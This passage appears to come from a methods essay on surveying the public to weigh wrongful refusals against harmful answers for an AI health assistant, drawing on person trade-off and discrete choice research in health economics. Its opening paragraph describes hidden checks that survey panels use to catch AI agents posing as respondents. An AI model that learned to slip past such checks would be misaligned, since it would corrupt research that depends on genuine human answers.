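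Panels now also have to screen out answers written by AI. Abdel Haq and colleagues hid a question in the page's code that only a program would answer, and gave an instruction that respondents had to remember until later in the survey. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that can use websites, failed the memory test in all four trials in spring 2025. Today's agents are much more capable, so researchers would have to test such checks again.

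### From public concerns to attributes

Skedgel reviewed 15 candidate attributes, including age, waiting time and lifestyle, for a survey on healthcare priorities. To qualify, an attribute needed both evidence of public support and a defensible ethical justification. AI developers need both tests too, because the public might support an AI system refusing a disliked group more often, and that support would not make it acceptable.

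Interviews can then show how people reason about the candidates. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine helping a hospital committee decide who should receive a kidney. The participants compared pairs of patients who differed in expected years of life gained, number of dependants, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

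Researchers often model such choices by multiplying each attribute by a fixed weight and adding the results, so a patient's second child adds as much to the score as the first. But one participant considered only whether a patient had any dependants, because losing a parent would be terrible whether there was one child or two. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar rules. Some also made one attribute depend on another, for example by counting children only if they were young. Four changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered as they talked it through.

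Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are, and Keswani and colleagues deliberately included two comparisons that people had found difficult in earlier research. A simple model might still predict average choices well, but it could give a misleading weight if, say, many people ignored any number of deaths below five. Researchers can check for this by using several levels of each attribute and testing whether the weight changes between them.

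Most participants in the interviews also thought that time on the waiting list mattered, but they gave different reasons: it indicated urgent need, it meant years of suffering on dialysis, or it gave the patient a fair claim to go next. A choice between patients would not have revealed these differences. "Wrongful refusal" could be just as ambiguous, since one respondent might picture a minor inconvenience and another a dying patient in pain. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* (2024), a plan for a person trade-off survey about treating children and adults, warns that respondents may bring in considerations such as treatment costs and effects on family members. Researchers therefore have to describe what happens to each person and state what is the same in both options.

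Survey questions should replace words such as "harmful" and "helpful" with the number of people to whom something specific happens. Even descriptions that seem clear can be too vague. Wickramasekera and colleagues found that respondents may not have distinguished between health problems that limited activities "a little of the time" and "some of the time". Counts are clearer, and a developer can compare them with the results of model tests.

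Attributes should not overlap. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants used age as a rough guide to life expectancy, so a survey that lists both could count the same concern twice. In a survey about when an AI system should refuse requests, "helpfulness" would overlap with the number of people wrongly refused. A survey can include both deaths and hospital admissions if the admissions cover only people who recover.

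Wickramasekera and colleagues also used their interviews to simplify the wording, replacing "disposable income" with "spending money". Researchers designing a refusal survey could use similar interviews to check whether people understand "out of one million" and believe the scenarios.

### What to leave out of the trade

Some outcomes should not be attributes. Almost all participants in the kidney interviews volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in the decision. Some were also wary of attributes that seemed unfair, such as the number of dependants, and suggested giving them little or no weight or using them only to break ties. A survey that offered fewer deaths in return for refusing people because of their religion would invite respondents to judge how many prevented deaths would justify discrimination.

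Before including an attribute in the survey, a developer can ask whether it would ever act on the result. If the law or a basic right rules out an option, no weight should make that option acceptable, and the survey should tell respondents that every assistant meets the requirement. The same applies to the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution. The developer should publish these exclusions, because each one removes a decision from the public. A separate equity-weight survey can still cover unintended differences in refusal rates between groups.

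### A list for the refusal survey

The list below is for an assistant that receives health questions which sound dangerous but usually have an innocent purpose. The levels are invented, and a developer would have to replace them with realistic estimates. All numbers are per million people who ask such a question.

| Attribute | Definition | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | They had a legitimate reason to ask and did not get the information | 1,000; 10,000; 50,000; 200,000 |
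| Delay | How long those people take to get the information elsewhere | 10 minutes; 1 hour; 1 day; 1 week |
| People admitted to hospital | They are injured because of an answer, spend a week in hospital and recover fully | 10; 50; 200; 1,000 |
| Deaths | People who die because of an answer | 1; 2; 10; 50 |
| Who is harmed | The people injured or killed | The people who asked; other people |

Every refusal is polite and includes a helpline number, and nobody who is wrongly refused suffers lasting injury. The assistants cost the same and are equally good at answering other questions. Respondents know how many people each assistant affects, but not who they will be.

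The levels determine which weights the survey can measure. The smallest gap between two refusal levels is 9,000 people and the largest gap in deaths is 49, which gives a ratio of about 184 refusals per death. The highest ratio comes from an option with 199,000 more refusals and one fewer death. If the other attributes are equal, the choices can locate weights between about 184 and 199,000. Someone who would accept a million wrongful refusals to prevent one death will always choose the option with fewer deaths, so the survey will show only that their weight is above 199,000. A pilot would show whether many people fall outside the range.

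### Language models as respondents

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so a developer might instead ask a language model what they would say. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, using pairs of fictional life stories that described a person's work, relationships, income and death. Respondents chose the life they would prefer for themselves, and the model, instructed to act as an adult American, chose between the same pairs. The main analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

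Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's answers correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. A person's choice was therefore easier to predict from the model's answer than from another person's, partly because the model was more consistent and partly because it tended to side with the majority. After adjusting for inconsistent answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it.

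With reasoning, the model was better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating the tradeoffs they would make. The researchers calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. The model's values were within 50% of the human ones without reasoning, but between 50% and 150% off with it. Without reasoning, the order of the stories affected the model's choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

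A simulated survey would also lose information about disagreement. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, 20% of people genuinely preferred the life that the majority rejected. Giving the model each respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to attitude questions did not meaningfully improve its results. The study therefore offers little support for using the model to simulate nurses or older adults separately.

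The life stories also concerned people's own lives, not rules for others. Refusals pose a further difficulty. Developers train models on when to refuse, so a model's answer about the right refusal rate might partly repeat its developer's existing policy, which the survey is meant to examine.

Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using language models to complement human data. A developer could use a model to find confusing questions or choose levels for a pilot, then recruit people for the main survey.

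Even a perfect prediction of the public's answers would not amount to its consent, just as an accurate election forecast does not replace the vote. A developer that relies only on simulated answers cannot truthfully say that it asked the public. Survey participants can object to the question, refuse to answer or change their minds, as four of the kidney participants did. They can also say whether they want officials to use their answers, which Skedgel asked respondents directly. A survey of 3,000 people does not give a developer everyone's consent either, and whether its results should bind anyone is a separate question.

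## Asking how many people helped one way equal one helped another

Of the three health methods, the person trade-off is the only one in which respondents give the tradeoff weight itself. Patrick, Bush and Chen devised the method in 1973 and called it the equivalence of numbers.

### From an opening choice to a number

Few people can name such a number straight away, so researchers often lead them to it through a series of choices. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, used this approach with 500 Chinese adults. In one task, respondents first chose between giving 100 people one extra year in full health and giving another 100 people ten extra years. Almost everyone should prefer the ten years. The researchers then cut the number of people getting ten years to 50 and asked again. Respondents who still preferred the ten-year programme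 next saw it with 25 people, while those who switched saw a number between 50 and 100. This method, known as bisection, kept halving the remaining range until it was about five people wide. Respondents then picked the number within it that made the two programmes equally good.

Someone who settles on 20 people values a ten-year gain five times as much as a one-year gain, because 100 divided by 20 is 5. More generally, suppose one programme moves *m* people from health state *w* to state *x*, and another moves *n* people from *y* to *z*. (In this formula, *w* is a health state, not the tradeoff weight.) If a respondent considers the programmes equally good, then

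n/m = (V(x) − V(w)) / (V(z) − V(y))

where V is the value of each state. Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, illustrate the formula with a respondent who is indifferent between saving 500 people who will be left blind and restoring 100 dying people to full health. With death at 0 and full health at 1, as for QALYs, living with blindness has a value of 100/500, or 1/5.

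The formula also implies answers to questions that respondents were not asked. If blindness has a value of 1/5, curing it is worth the remaining 4/5, so curing 125 blind people should be as good as saving 100 lives. A respondent who gave the original answer might well reject that conclusion.

### A question about refusals

A person trade-off for the health assistant could read as follows.

> A million people will ask an AI assistant health questions that sound dangerous. Its developer can make only one of two improvements. Improvement A would prevent ten deaths caused by the assistant's answers. Improvement B would help ten people who have a good reason to ask. Without it, the assistant would refuse them and they would wait a day to get the information elsewhere. Which improvement should the developer make, or are they equally good?

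Nearly everyone will choose A. The plausible answers cover a much wider range than in the Chinese survey, so the researchers could keep multiplying the number of people B helps by ten until the respondent switches to B, and then narrow the range.

| People helped by B | One respondent's choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | A |
| 100 | A |
| 1,000 | A |
| 10,000 | A |
| 100,000 | B |
| 30,000 | A |
| 50,000 | B |
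| 40,000 | Equally good |

This respondent's weight is 40,000/10, or 4,000 wrongful refusals per death. In the formula, if preventing a death has a value of 1, sparing someone a day's wait has a value of 1/4,000. With this weight, the assistant should refuse when the chance that an answer would lead to a death is above 1 in 4,001. It should refuse a question if answering it would lead to ten deaths per 1,000 people asking, and answer one if doing so would lead to one death per 10,000.

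Nord (1995), in *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs*, warns that the starting number can influence respondents' answers. Researchers could start half the sample at ten people and work up, and the other half at a million and work down. Nord also recommends that respondents consider the arguments on both sides, then reconsider their first answer after seeing what it implies. The respondent in the table would learn that, under their answer, the developer would turn away up to 4,000 people to prevent one death, and could then change the number. Even with these precautions, individual answers contain a lot of random error, so the method needs fairly large samples.

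### Three conditions behind the formula

Researchers used person trade-offs for more than three decades before anyone worked out what assumptions the formula requires. Doctor and colleagues proved that the formula follows from three conditions on a decision-maker's preferences, if the decision-maker also weighs uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. Each condition requires certain pairs of policies to be equally good. The examples below involve two equal-sized groups of patients.

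| Condition | Two policies that must be equally good | A reason to prefer one of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Anonymity:** it does not matter who benefits | Group 1 goes from poor to good health and group 2 stays in poor health, or the reverse | One group has waited longer or has been treated unfairly before |
| **Marginality:** only each patient's own chances matter, not how they combine | A coin toss decides whether both groups go from poor to good health or neither does; or it decides which one of the two groups does | The first policy might help nobody, while the second always leaves the groups unequal |
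| **Additivity:** improvements add up, whoever receives them | Group 1 goes from fair to good health and group 2 from poor to fair; or group 1 stays in fair health and group 2 goes from poor to good | The first policy helps both groups, while the second helps only one |

Doctor and colleagues gave 113 students in Los Angeles and Rotterdam two tests of marginality and one of additivity. About 40% rated the policies equally good in each marginality test, but only about 25% rated them equally good in both. In the additivity test, a clear majority preferred the policy that helped both groups, even though either policy would leave one group in good health and the other in fair health. The experiment did not test anonymity.

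These tests were strict because even a slight preference counted as a failure. Thirty of the students in effect answered one of the marginality questions twice, and a fifth of them switched between indifference and a preference.

The marginality results are also weaker evidence against the method than they look, because the tests involve a coin toss, whereas ordinary person trade-offs describe outcomes that are certain. Someone who cares only about how many recover, but dislikes taking risks with patients' health, would prefer helping one group for certain to an even chance of helping both or neither, and so would fail the test. Their answers to questions without chance could still fit the formula perfectly. The additivity test involved no chance, so its result is harder to dismiss.

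Without additivity, researchers can't subtract the value of one health state from that of another. Doctor and colleagues show that a more general formula without this condition still holds if people satisfy the other two. Under that formula, the blindness answer means only that saving someone who will be blind is worth a fifth as much as saving someone who will be fully healthy. Researchers have to ask separately about the value of curing blindness.

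This restriction is acceptable in a refusal survey because the weight of 4,000 comes from comparing waits directly with deaths, without subtraction. But a developer that measured the harms of a one-week wait and a one-day wait could not assume that the difference between them equals the value of shortening a wait from a week to a day.

The conditions cause more trouble for anyone who chooses the method to capture fairness, one of the main arguments for it. Respondents can consider fairness when they give a number, but problems arise when researchers convert that number into a fixed value per person and apply it elsewhere. If people dislike leaving one group out, the value of helping group 2 depends on what happens to group 1, and no fixed value can represent that. Doctor and colleagues conclude that the formula can accommodate some concerns about inequality but not others. A developer that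 applied the weight of 4,000 everywhere would treat 4,000 wrongful refusals spread across the population as equal to 4,000 that all fell on cancer patients.

### Trading people and trading time

Interviews show how strongly concerns about fairness can affect the numbers people give. In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) asked 64 Americans, many of them recruited at an airport, a laundromat and a veterans' hospital, to think aloud as they answered two kinds of question. In a time trade-off, participants compared two imaginary friends, for example one who would live 50 years with paraplegia and another who would live fewer years in perfect health. In a person trade-off, they imagined serving on a panel choosing between two treatment programmes. The researchers used each person's answer about time to predict their answer about people. For instance,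 someone who considered 40 healthy years as good as 50 years with paraplegia should consider saving 100 people without paraplegia as good as saving 125 people with it.

| Programme compared with the baseline | Baseline | Median predicted from time trade-off | Median in person trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the lives of people who already have paraplegia | Saving 100 healthy people | 130 | 100 |
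| Preventing paraplegia after a spinal injury | Saving 100 healthy people | 176 | 135 |
| Curing moderate leg pain | Curing 100 people of severe shortness of breath | 323 | 650 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. In that group, 91% of participants gave equal value to saving people with and without paraplegia. When explaining their answers, 68% mentioned a consideration other than the size of the health benefit, usually that the lives were of equal worth, compared with 5% when they answered the time trade-off. One woman said the earlier question had been about how an illness would affect her, but "as people, I value them equally".

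The two paraplegia questions also show the problem with calculating the value of preventing a condition by subtracting the value of life with it from 1. If saving 100 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 healthy people, the formula gives life with paraplegia a value of 1, the same as full health, and preventing paraplegia is worth nothing. Yet participants asked about prevention considered 135 cases prevented as good as 100 lives saved, which makes prevention worth about 0.74 and life with paraplegia about 0.26. These are medians from two groups of only 22 people, but the gap is far too wide to ignore when building a value set. People can believe that disabled people have an equal claim to be saved without believing that disability is harmless.

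The leg pain question was more like comparing refusals with deaths, because one outcome was much milder than the other. Almost all participants talked about how much people would suffer, and few mentioned equality, but their numbers varied enormously. At least a quarter would have put the 100 people who struggled to breathe first, no matter how many others could be cured of leg pain.

### Answers that do not multiply

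If curing 20 people of condition B is as good as curing 10 of condition A, and curing 30 people of C is as good as curing 10 of B, then curing 60 people of C should be as good as curing 10 of A. This property is called multiplicative transitivity, and any set of weights a developer uses to compare several outcomes depends on it.

People's answers are often inconsistent across comparisons. In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), a survey of economics students found that treatments that appeared ten times as valuable in one comparison appeared 100 times as valuable in others. The study concluded that person trade-offs could not replace established methods until researchers found a way to get acceptably consistent answers. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya asked members of the public about priorities between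 patients of different ages. Very few of the answers were consistent when multiplied together.

Some researchers suggested that concern for fairness caused the inconsistency. A respondent who wants to give every patient an equal opportunity for treatment will pull all the ratios towards one to one, and the products will no longer match. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, tested this explanation with 20 people, mostly students, by also asking how many times as bad one condition was as another. Fairness should not affect those answers, because the question does not involve allocating treatment, but they were still inconsistent. On average, participants judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, and total blindness 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying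 these figures implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but the direct answer was 0.106, more than four times as high.

Person trade-offs in the same experiment were inconsistent in the same direction and by a similar amount. Baron and colleagues suggest that people start from one condition and adjust too little for the difference between it and the next. This would be a serious problem for a refusal survey, because its outcomes differ so much in severity. Suppose a respondent considers 200 one-day waits as bad as one week in hospital, and 100 such hospital stays as bad as one death. The implied weight is 20,000 waits per death, but the same person might give 4,000 when asked directly. If a question leads to one death per 10,000 people asking, the assistant should refuse it if the developer uses the implied weight but answer it if the developer uses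 the direct one.

One remedy is to show people the inconsistency and let them fix it. Baron and colleagues did this in interviews with 22 people, explaining that a health insurer would not know which of their answers to use. Essentially all were willing to try. The average inconsistency in their person trade-offs fell from 1.06 to 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, and their answers moved somewhat closer to those they gave on a rating scale. In a further experiment with 60 students, training on one way of judging conditions also made answers to another more consistent. This is some evidence that people were expressing their opinions more accurately, rather than just making the numbers agree. Baron and colleagues caution that consistent answers are not necessarily valid.

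Another remedy is to check for simpler contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Dolan and Tsuchiya found that answers multiplied correctly on average once they excluded people with circular rankings like this. Excluding them makes the average more usable, but the survey is meant to represent the public, so a developer should set the exclusion rule in advance and publish how many people it excluded.

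A related check varies the number of people while keeping the comparison the same. The formula depends only on the ratio, so ten deaths and 100 deaths should give the same weight. In *The validity of person tradeoff measurements* (2004), Damschroder, Baron and colleagues asked 95 people to compare foot numbness, leg paralysis and quadriplegia, with either ten or 100 people in the reference group. The relative values were significantly lower with 100. Answering on a computer instead of in an interview made no difference to the results, which is useful for planning a large online survey.

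### Respondents who will not trade

Many people give answers that don't really trade one condition against another. In the same study, 21% of answers treated helping equal numbers of patients as equally good, whatever their conditions, and another 13% were extremely high. The extreme answers can have no upper limit. In the 2005 interviews, when participants could not name a number of leg pain patients, researchers started from six billion, roughly the world's population at the time. One woman said she would still cure the hundred people who were short of breath and "let the six billion deal with it".

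An answer of this kind may be a sincere judgement that no amount of minor harm adds up to a severe one. It may also be a protest against the question or a way to avoid thinking about it. Two people whom Damschroder and colleagues excluded from their interviews had objected to the questions outright, and one compared the choice to deciding which of your children you love more.

*Refusals to Make Trade-Offs* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2004) tested whether sparing respondents the decision would make the question less upsetting. Half of the 1,754 online respondents had to choose which of two treatment programmes to fund. The others read that two groups had already been treated and judged which group had benefited more. People who only judged the benefit were less outraged, but their odds of refusing to trade were nearly six times as high. This is puzzling because outrage was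 associated with refusing within each version. One possible explanation is that people who have to decide feel obliged to find an answer.

The refusal question above therefore asks what the developer should do, not which group of users is worse off. A sensible follow-up for anyone who still prefers preventing ten deaths to helping a million people would offer the answers "a larger number would change my mind", "no number would" and "I object to the question". The developer should report how many people chose each answer, and should not quietly replace their answers with a million, since a few arbitrary numbers that large would dominate an average. If a third of the public held that no number of one-day waits could justify a death, that would be an important finding, but a hard one to act on, because an assistant that answers health questions at all will occasionally contribute to a death.

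### Large benefits for a few or small ones for many

A fixed weight also implies that small harms add up in proportion, so a ten-minute delay for 6,000 people is as bad as 1,000 hours of delay split equally among any other number of people. The survey by Fang and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for health gains. Respondents judged how many people would have to gain ten more years in full health for a programme to be as good as each of five others. Those five each provided 100 years in total, ranging from one year each for 100 people to 50 years each for two people. A respondent who cared only about the total would always answer ten.

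Fang and colleagues classified 79% of respondents as caring about more than the total benefit. When the alternative was one year each for 100 people, 89% gave answers that favoured spreading the benefit. When it was 20 years each for five people, 78% favoured concentrating it. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and estimated that preferences shift from spreading to concentrating at a gain of 4.6 years per person. They suggest that health services could use this threshold to give extra priority to treatments with very large benefits.

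The survey's design may explain both findings. An answer above ten people counted as a preference for spreading when the alternative gain was shorter than ten years, and as a preference for concentrating when it was longer, so anything that pushed answers upwards would produce both results. Respondents could answer up to 100 people in the one-year task and 200 in the 20-year and 50-year tasks, and Fang and colleagues report that they tended to pick the larger numbers in each drop-down list. In the five-year task, where the limit was 20, the average answer was below ten. The fitted curve also gives the lowest value per year of life to gains of about ten years, the gain that every other programme was compared with.

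Fang and colleagues argue that the limits don't affect the pattern because only the comparison with ten matters, but a bias towards high numbers would change that comparison. Earlier surveys from Norway and Spain, which they cite, found the opposite shift, with people concentrating small gains and spreading larger ones. The threshold of 4.6 years is therefore not yet a safe basis for policy.

For refusals, it still matters whether small harms add up. A developer should ask separately about ten-minute, one-day and one-week waits, rather than measure one and scale the result. The range of permitted answers should extend by the same ratio above and below the answer that would keep the total the same. If that answer is 1,000 people, for example, the range could run from ten to 100,000.

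### From ten experts to public comparisons

The best-known use of person trade-offs is in the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It relies on disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death, the reverse of QALY weights. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts valued 483 health states to produce the weights published in 1996, and other researchers criticised the reliance on so few people, all of them experts.

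The procedure also drew criticism. Participants answered two different questions about each condition and had to change their answers if the two did not satisfy a particular mathematical relationship. Mansley and Elbasha (2003) showed in *Preferences and person trade‐offs* that a perfectly logical person could violate that relationship. Someone who believes in equal access to life-saving treatment, as most of those interviewed about paraplegia did, might do so. Baron and colleagues used gentler consistency checks, asking people whether they could make their numbers agree and still express their true opinions. A refusal survey should let respondents answer no to that question.

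The Global Burden of Disease study began surveying the public for its 2010 edition, using a new method described in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012). More than 30,000 people, in surveys in five countries and online, read descriptions of two people in different states of health and said which one was healthier. Statisticians can estimate the distance between two states from how lopsided the choices are, as developers do when they fit a reward model. The study still used person trade-offs, but in a smaller role, asking about the overall benefit of different health programmes to place the results on the scale from 0 to 1.

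Some later studies have dropped the person trade-off altogether. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) included "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared, to set the ends of the scale without a person trade-off. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) also used paired comparisons, with 3,994 respondents, and fitted the results to the scale statistically.

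Paired comparisons are much easier to answer, but asking who is healthier is not the same as asking whom to help. In their simplest form, they would also fail for the health assistant. Practically everyone agrees that dying is worse than waiting a day for information, so their answers cannot show whether it is 100 times worse or a million times worse. The Global Burden of Disease study could measure such large differences because its 220 health states included many of intermediate severity. A refusal survey has only a few outcomes, so if it uses simple choices, the options have to include numbers of people.

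## Estimating weights from repeated choices

A person trade-off requires respondents to give a number, which many cannot or will not do. A discrete choice experiment asks them only to choose between options. A question about the health assistant, using invented figures, might read as follows.

> Two AI assistants each handle 10,000 conversations in which people ask health questions that sound dangerous. Assistant A gives 2 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 100 people. Assistant B gives 4 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 20 people. They are otherwise identical. Which one should the developer release?

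Screening tests make the same two kinds of error, and health researchers have used people's choices to weigh one against the other. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* examines scans for bowel cancer, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy and a missed cancer can be fatal. Patients and healthcare professionals would on average accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, but only six to find one more polyp, a growth that may later become cancerous. The study was prompted by software that helps radiologists read the scans, which finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. In an earlier mammography study, which the paper uses for comparison, women would accept 500 false alarms to find one more breast cancer.

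The gap between 2,250 and six shows why a survey should measure different harms separately. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave two samples of the UK public separate figures for deaths prevented, false alarms, missed cancers and overdiagnoses. The example here uses a single category of harm only to keep the arithmetic short.

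### Designing the choices

The full list of attributes for the refusal survey allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 512 different assistants, which make 130,816 possible pairs. Each person can answer only a handful of these, so researchers select a few dozen pairs and divide them among respondents. *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* (Whitty, Walker and colleagues, 2014) used seven attributes for deciding which health technologies to fund. It split 72 pairs into 12 versions of the survey, with six pairs in each.

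Researchers commonly select the pairs with either an orthogonal or an efficient design. In an orthogonal design, the levels of each attribute appear in balanced combinations with the levels of every other, so the attributes vary independently. In an efficient design, a computer searches for the pairs that should give the most precise estimates, often starting from a guess about the weights. A bad guess can make the estimates less precise, which is one reason to run a pilot first. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes a free survey tool that allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, because longer lists tire respondents and require much larger samples. The refusal list has five attributes, one fewer than the maximum.

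Independent variation matters because each pair has its own exchange rate. Assistant A gives two fewer harmful answers than B but wrongly refuses 80 more people, so someone who thinks carefully and prefers A must have a weight above 40. If every pair in the survey offered 40 refusals per harmful answer, the researchers would learn only whether people's weights were above or below 40. They therefore need pairs with a range of rates, such as ten and 100. Pairs in which one assistant makes fewer errors of both kinds have no exchange rate. Nearly everyone picks the better assistant, so these pairs are useful mainly for catching people who aren't reading.

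### From choices to a weight

Researchers usually analyse the answers with a random utility model. They assume that each option has a utility, meaning its overall value to the respondent, and that the respondent chooses the option with the highest utility. Utility has two parts:

U = V + ε

V depends on the attributes. The random part, ε, covers everything the researchers did not measure, such as a respondent's mood or a misread number. For the health assistant, suppose that

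V = −0.60 × harmful answers − 0.02 × wrongful refusals

with both errors counted per 10,000 conversations. The figures −0.60 and −0.02, also invented, are coefficients, and each is the change in utility from one more error of that kind.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2 × −0.60 = −1.20 | 4 × −0.60 = −2.40 |
| Wrongful refusals | 100 × −0.02 = −2.00 | 20 × −0.02 = −0.40 |
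| V | −3.20 | −2.80 |

With a standard assumption about the distribution of ε, the probability of choosing A follows the logit formula, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula with V in place of the reward model's scores. V is 0.40 lower for A than for B, so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.40)) ≈ 0.40

and about 40% of respondents should choose A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, whereas here the researchers build the score from stated quantities and can see what each one contributes.

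The tradeoff weight is the ratio of the two coefficients, 0.60/0.02 = 30. Giving one more harmful answer and wrongly refusing 30 fewer people leaves V unchanged. A's errors are as bad as 2 × 30 + 100 = 160 wrongful refusals and B's are as bad as 4 × 30 + 20 = 140, so B is slightly better. With a weight of 30, the assistant should refuse a question when more than one in 31 of the people asking it would cause harm with the answer.

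In a real survey, researchers observe the choices and have to estimate the coefficients. Suppose 40% of respondents choose A over B. Under the logit formula, the difference in V equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(40/60) = −0.405. One equation cannot determine two coefficients. Values of −0.20 and −0.01 fit the result as well as −0.60 and −0.02 do, but they give a weight of 20 instead of 30.

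A second question with a different exchange rate solves the problem. Suppose A's wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 60, everything else stays the same, and 60% now choose A. The log odds of choosing A rise from −0.405 to +0.405, so removing 40 refusals added 0.81 to the difference in V, or about 0.02 per refusal. A still has 40 more refusals than B, which lowers the difference by 0.81. B's two extra harmful answers must therefore raise it by 0.405 + 0.81 = 1.215, or about 0.61 each. This makes the weight on a harmful answer about 30 times the weight on a wrongful refusal.

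Real surveys have many more questions than coefficients, and no set of coefficients fits every result perfectly. Researchers calculate the probability of each observed choice under a given set of coefficients and multiply these probabilities. The product is called the likelihood, and a computer searches for the coefficients that maximize it. For example, if 40 of 100 people choose A, the likelihood is *p*⁴⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, where *p* is the predicted probability of choosing A. This likelihood is highest when *p* is 0.40.

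To check whether people consider the tenth harmful answer as bad as the first, researchers can estimate a separate coefficient for each level.

### Why coefficients from two surveys can't be compared directly

Suppose the developer repeats the survey in another country and gets coefficients of −0.30 and −0.01. People there might care half as much about both errors, or they might care just as much but answer less consistently because they were tired or found the translation confusing. The logit formula fixes the size of the random part, so extra randomness in the answers moves every coefficient closer to zero. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Economists call this the scale problem. The model now predicts that 45% of people will choose A, but the weight is still 30 because scale multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. A developer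 should therefore compare weights between countries rather than coefficients.

The problem affects the largest choice experiment on ethical principles for AI described so far. Carroll and colleagues asked each of their 829 participants to make 11 choices between two AI systems, each with four of the 11 principles. For almost every principle, the coefficient was smaller in China than in Australia (0.04 versus 0.36 for avoiding harm). Carroll and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants put less emphasis on these principles, but they also came from a different online panel, and noisier answers would also have made the coefficients smaller.

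Carroll and colleagues tested for this by fitting one set of coefficients to everyone and then a separate set for each country. The separate sets fitted significantly better, which means that tastes, noise or both differed between countries. Noise can't explain all of the difference, because it shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, and the order of the coefficients also differed. The coefficient for fairness was almost twice the one for privacy in China, but less than half of it in Australia.

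### Differences between people

A predicted share of 40% for assistant A could arise in two ways. Everyone might find the choice close and pick A four times out of ten, or 40% of people might have a weight of 100 and always pick A while the rest have a weight of 10 and always pick B. A simple logit gives everyone the same coefficients, so in the second case it would produce a weight that nobody holds. Researchers can distinguish the two cases because each person answers several questions.

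In a mixed logit, researchers let the coefficients vary from person to person and estimate the average and spread of each one. They have to choose the shape of each distribution in advance, and a poor choice can cause problems. If they use a normal distribution for wrongful refusals, some people in the model will have a coefficient close to zero, and dividing by it will give them an enormous weight. Others will have a positive coefficient, as if they wanted more people wrongly turned away. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, dealt with the second problem by requiring everyone in the model to prefer an above-average salary.

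Carroll and colleagues tried a mixed logit, found that it fitted worse than a simple logit, and set it aside. This result is odd because a mixed logit with no spread in its weights is the same as a simple logit, so a well-estimated mixed logit should fit at least as well. The worse fit is more likely due to a problem with the estimation than to people having the same weights.

Carroll and colleagues had more success with latent class analysis. In this method, researchers assume that the population contains a small number of groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimate the size of each group and each respondent's probability of belonging to it. They try different numbers of groups and keep the number that fits best after a penalty for complexity. Carroll and colleagues kept four. The table shows the choices predicted by some of their coefficients between two systems that are identical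 except that one has the named principle and the other has solidarity, the least popular principle overall.

| Group | Share of sample | Privacy | Avoiding harm | Fairness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 83% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 56% | 54% | 64% | 53% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 50% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Safety conscious | 8% | 66% | 89% | 63% | 67% |

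In the simple logit for the whole sample, people choose the privacy system only 56% of the time. That average combines a small group that cares a great deal about privacy with a large one that seems not to care at all. People who judged the systems in a medical setting were more likely to be in the safety-conscious group, while attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of it made no significant difference.

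The largest group, 47% of the sample, is hard to interpret. Carroll and colleagues labelled its members "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they may trust institutions to oversee AI, because responsibility was the only principle with a coefficient significantly above zero. In that experiment, responsibility meant that developers accept legal liability for malfunctions and protect whistleblowers. But people who clicked at random would produce almost the same coefficients. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* screened out bad data of this kind by adding a "garbage class" with every coefficient fixed at zero and removing anyone with a more than 50% chance of belonging to it. Carroll and colleagues checked attention only once, at the start of the survey, so nobody can tell how much of the 47% is indifference and how much is fatigue. The result therefore does not show that almost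 half the public has no view on AI ethics.

A developer that used a garbage class to remove people who seemed to choose at random from a refusal survey should publish the weight with and without them. People who consider two assistants equally good also choose at random, and their answers are legitimate.

### Ignored attributes, shortcuts and hypothetical answers

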